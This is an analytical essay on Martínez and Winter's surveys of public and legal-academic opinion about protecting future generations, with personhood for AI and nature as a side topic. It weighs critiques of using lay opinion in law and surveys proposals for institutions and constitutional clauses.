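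Missouri's *HB 2286* would deny personhood to animals, plants, land and bodies of water as well as AI. A similar bill in Washington state followed a vote in Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights. These bills conflict with the 2021 answers more on rivers than on AI, since a narrow majority of respondents endorsed personhood for at least some of the environment. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

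## The ten-country survey and the arguments built on public opinion

The 2021 surveys covered legal academics at English-speaking and common-law universities, and adults in one country. To see whether people elsewhere share the respondents' views, Martínez and Winter questioned 2,938 lay people in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They circulated the results as a working paper in 2022 and published the final version in 2025.

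In the abstract of *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations*, they report that respondents widely endorsed:

- more legal protection for future people than the law gives them now
- personhood and standing for at least some people in the near and far future
- putting future people's interests ahead of present people's in some national and international lawmaking scenarios

The abstract gives no percentages and no results for individual countries. With an average of 294 respondents per country, a national percentage would have a margin of error of about six points even in a random sample. A majority could also agree overall even if most respondents in one country did not. If 60 per cent agreed in nine equally sized national samples and 30 per cent in the tenth, the overall rate would still be 57 per cent.

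The result on standing is surprising, because fewer than half of US respondents in 2021 thought that future people should be able to sue. People in other countries may be more supportive, Martínez and Winter may have worded the question differently, or "widely" may not mean a majority. Translation could also matter. In Japanese, for example, the legal term for a corporate person (*hōjin*) differs from the everyday word for a human being (*hito*), so answers to a question about "persons" could depend on the translator's choice of word.

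The sample includes both common-law and civil-law countries, but South Africa is the only one outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The sample includes no very poor countries, where people might have more reason to put the present first.

### "Common sense" and a "democratic mandate"

Martínez and Winter drew their boldest conclusions in their Verfassungsblog post of August 2022, which relies only on the two 2021 surveys. Their argument runs as follows:

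1. Legal academics and lay people think the law should protect far-future people much more than it does.
2. Legal academics think the law can do so predictably and feasibly.
3. These beliefs hold across major demographic groups, including liberals and conservatives.
4. Legal longtermism is therefore common sense, and even a "democratic mandate".
5. Its advocates should therefore concentrate less on convincing people of its principles and more on turning those principles into policy.

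Martínez and Winter present the last step only as one possible takeaway. They are responding to an assumption they see in earlier work, that few people find longtermist principles intuitive and that advocates must first win the public over.

The second step depends on the academics' forecasts, which were inconsistent, and neither survey asked lay people whether the law can influence the distant future. The ten-country survey strengthens the third step. Martínez and Winter therefore say in their chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad) that support is independent of culture as well as gender and politics.

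The fourth step is the hardest to defend. A mandate usually comes from an election, in which voters choose between programmes and then live with the result, and the survey respondents did neither. Even if they had, the argument would need a further premise to get from what people want to what the law should do.

### Should the law follow lay opinion?

In their paper on sentient AI, Martínez and Winter treat this premise as a condition. They argue that if lay attitudes should inform legal doctrine and policy, then the survey results have implications for reform. They call the view that lay attitudes should inform law the "folk law thesis" or the "Democratic If-then Approach", and note that scholars disagree about it depending on how democratic or technocratic they think law should be. The Verfassungsblog post omits the condition.

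The name "folk law thesis" can mislead because Tobia uses it for a different claim. In *Law and the Cognitive Science of Ordinary Concepts* (2021), it means that ordinary concepts are at the heart of central legal concepts, such as consent and causation. Whether a legal concept *should* resemble the ordinary one is a separate question. Someone could believe that the legal concept of causation grew out of the everyday one and still think judges should ignore opinion polls.

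Critics also doubt how much lay people can reveal about legal concepts. Felipe Jiménez, who wrote the chapter on the limits of experimental jurisprudence in the same Cambridge handbook, has argued that legal concepts get their content largely from the practice of lawyers and officials. US respondents may have used "person" in its everyday sense, as their answers about corporations suggest. If so, a court can learn little about the legal category from their willingness to apply the word to future people.

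Tobia defends the method by arguing that legal philosophers already appeal to intuitions that "we" supposedly share. Tobia (2023) points out in *Methodology and Innovation in Jurisprudence* that "we" could mean everyone, the citizens of one country, ordinary people, legal experts or officials. Researchers can survey whichever group a theory is about. If Jiménez is right that legal concepts belong to lawyers, researchers can survey lawyers, as Martínez and Winter did in their first study.

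This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that the law should follow the survey answers. Jonathan Lewis also sees a role for experimental jurisprudence in disputes over legal concepts, but he accepts that it cannot by itself determine which concepts the law should apply.

Jiménez's objection has less force against the questions about protection. Citizens need no legal training to have a view on how much their government should do for people in the year 2200, and a democracy has good reason to give that view some weight. But anyone who relies on public opinion has to do so consistently. It would support more protection for sentient AI but count against giving it personhood or standing, which is roughly what Martínez and Winter conclude. Relying on it would also leave future people dependent on the goodwill of the living. If opinion turned against them, the mandate for protecting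 them would disappear, even though their interests had not changed.

### How much do people care about the far future?

US respondents wanted more protection for eight of the nine groups on the list, all except corporations, but they could rate a group highly without giving anything up. Many laws that help the far future require trade-offs. For example, a government that spends more on burying nuclear waste has less for hospitals.

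The lawmaking scenarios in the ten-country survey partly answer this objection, because they set future people's interests against present people's. Respondents sided with future people in "some" scenarios, which is better evidence of concern than any rating. But those scenarios could be a minority, and the result depends on what was at stake in each. Most people would presumably accept a small inconvenience now to prevent a disaster later. The choices were also hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by putting future people first.

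The ratings fit weak longtermism better than strong longtermism. US respondents wanted less protection for far-future people than for near-future people, and far less than for people inside the jurisdiction. Someone who thought the far future mattered more than anything else would be unlikely to answer this way. But even weak longtermism requires the long-term future to be a key priority, and far-future people came seventh out of nine, below unions. Respondents did want the far future to have much more protection than they thought it had, but someone can want to raise a very low level of protection without making it a priority.

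In a separate study, *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations*, Law and Syropoulos (2025) compared Americans' own concern for future generations with the concern they attributed to their society, and found that Americans underestimated how much their society cares. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases like this, where many people hold a view while wrongly believing that few others do.

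In Good Good Good's *New study*, the researchers describe the questions behind their 2026 findings. They asked participants how many generations ahead elected officials should consider when making laws and policy. They also showed participants a list of the present generation and the next 50, which reached 1,250 years ahead at 25 years per generation, and asked how many of them deserved moral concern. Participants underestimated how far into the future other people's concern extends.

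If this is right, Martínez and Winter have a point about persuasion. Politicians may neglect the future partly because they think voters don't care about it, and advocates could correct that mistake without changing anyone's values. But another possible explanation for the gap is that people exaggerate their own concern to appear caring and are more realistic about everyone else's.

### Can people who do not exist yet have rights?

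Respondents can want more protection for future people without thinking that those people have rights today. The questions on personhood and standing are closer to that idea, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether people who don't exist yet can have rights now.

Pinto e Netto argues from constitutional law that the category "future generations" is too vague to settle who holds a right, what the right covers and who may enforce it, all of which a court has to know. Some writers include children who are already alive, while others mean only people not yet born. Even the second definition has no stable boundary, because people leave the category every second as they are born. It also includes both people who will live in thirty years and people who will live in three thousand, whose interests may conflict.

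Pinto e Netto also thinks such rights are unnecessary. Constitutions already impose duties on the state that don't depend on any individual holding a right, and these can protect the conditions in which later people will live. For example, a government could have a duty to keep rivers clean without owing it to a particular person in 2300. Talk of future generations' rights may also distract from what governments owe people now.

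This objection can hold even if the idea is popular. Pinto e Netto cites the ten-country survey on the intuitive appeal of protecting the long-term future and accepts that criticism of the idea may be unpopular. The survey's first finding, that people want more protection, is compatible with the objection. The finding on personhood and standing conflicts with it, but respondents could endorse these for "some" future people without specifying which ones.

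In *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, Floris (2026) argues that future people already have rights. Floris imagines that people today spend resources on trivial benefits for themselves instead of using them to limit climate damage that would hurt people in two thousand years. A century later, another generation solves the climate problem, so nobody in the distant future suffers from it. Floris thinks the first decision still wronged those distant people, because it ignored their claims. Since the harm never occurred, the wrong must lie in the decision itself. If that decision wrongs them when it is made, they must already have rights.

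Floris responds to the objection that people who do not exist cannot hold rights by comparing future people to the dead. We can respect a dead woman's wishes because they were hers, even though she no longer exists. Similarly, future people can constrain what we do as "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist.

A further difficulty is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A large climate policy changes when and with whom people have children, so it changes who will be born. The people who live with a damaged climate in two thousand years would not have existed under the better policy, so it is unclear how they can complain about a decision to which they owe their lives. Floris doesn't claim to solve the problem fully, but suggests that a duty to respect future people doesn't require knowing which individuals they will be, because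 whoever comes to exist will be a person.

Floris nevertheless gives expected persons weaker rights than living ones. Being likely to become a person matters only because being a person matters, and Floris argues that whatever gets its value from something else is less valuable than its source. The chance to provide education to a poor community, for instance, is worth less than providing it. This is the most doubtful step in the argument, since the chance may be worth less only because the education might never be provided. If so, future people who are almost certain to exist should have almost the same rights as people alive today.

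Weaker rights can still prevail when more is at stake. Protection from severe climate damage outweighs a trivial benefit, even if the people who need the protection have a lower moral status for now. But if the same resources could feed people who are malnourished today, and both interests were equally strong, Floris would put the living first. Survey respondents similarly rated future people below present people but favored future people in some scenarios. Floris accepts that the view is incompatible with strong longtermism, but thinks it is compatible with weak longtermism.

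Floris and Pinto e Netto could both be right on many points, because Pinto e Netto criticizes constitutional rights, while Floris defends moral rights, which can exist even if no judge can identify who holds them.

### From principle to policy

People can agree that the law should protect the future without agreeing on how. Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed government research institutions, assessments of how policies affect future people, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a separate legislative house for future generations. A respondent who gave far-future people a rating of 80 might support all of these or none. Some appealing ideas may also not work. For example, John has argued that just giving young people more political power would be unlikely to make governments much less short-sighted.

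Martínez and Winter's 2021 survey of US adults did not ask about such institutions. Two years after the Verfassungsblog post, Fairbrother (2024), in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, wrote that nobody had yet studied public attitudes to them. Fairbrother's team compared the popularity of ten possible institutions among people in Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States. Law and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, concluded that policymakers can introduce institutions for future generations with confidence because the public supports them. Studies like these are a better guide to policy than a general protection rating because they measure support for something a legislature could create.

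Lawmakers have mentioned future generations most often in constitutions. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found such references in 81 of 196 national constitutions (41 per cent) in 2021. The Verfassungsblog post cites their research but puts the share at roughly a third. It adds that 62 per cent of these constitutions mention future generations in connection with environmental protection, 35 per cent in connection with natural resources, and 22 per cent without another theme (the categories overlap).

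Martínez and Winter see these clauses as a sign that policymakers are coming to accept some longtermist principles. But adopting a constitutional clause can take little more commitment than answering a survey, because the clause need not oblige the government to spend anything or give anyone a way to enforce it. The wording can also be ambiguous. *Defining Future Generations* lists South Africa's constitution as one that explicitly gives future generations rights. Its environmental clause gives "everyone" a right to have the environment protected "for the benefit of present and future generations", which could equally mean that living people hold the right and later people benefit from it.

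Martínez and Winter also want lawmakers to design policies around biases such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. A fixed rule that reserves money for preventing catastrophes, for example, would spare legislators the yearly temptation to spend it on something else. Their reasoning assumes that the survey answers reveal what people want and that biases get in the way when they act. But people may find out what they want only when they have to give something up for it. The surveys cannot be used to tell which interpretation is right, because they did not observe anyone making such a choice.

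A reader commenting on the post raised another drawback of rules that are hard to change. Moral views change, as they have on homosexuality and drugs, so a law meant to protect future people might impose values they reject. This objection is stronger against detailed constitutional rules than against, for example, measures to prevent human extinction, which leave people able to change their minds.

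In court, the surveys could serve as evidence of how ordinary people understand a legal term. A dissenting opinion in the US Supreme Court has already cited an experimental study of how ordinary readers understand negated conjunctions, according to The Experimental Philosophy Blog. An example is "no food and drink", which could forbid each of them or only the two together. Martínez and Winter's personhood question is less suitable for this purpose because it asked who counts as a person insofar as the law *should* protect persons. The answers therefore mix the meaning of the word with opinions about who deserves protection.

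In their post, Martínez and Winter name no court or legislature that had relied on their surveys, and there seems to be no prominent later example. Courts still face the underlying question. According to Verfassungsblog's *future generations* page, an advisory opinion was pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in March 2026 on whether human rights law can protect future generations from climate harm. The African Charter protects "peoples", an open-ended term that could include those who come later. South Africa is the only African country in the ten-country survey, so the judges could learn little from it about how people across the continent understand the word.
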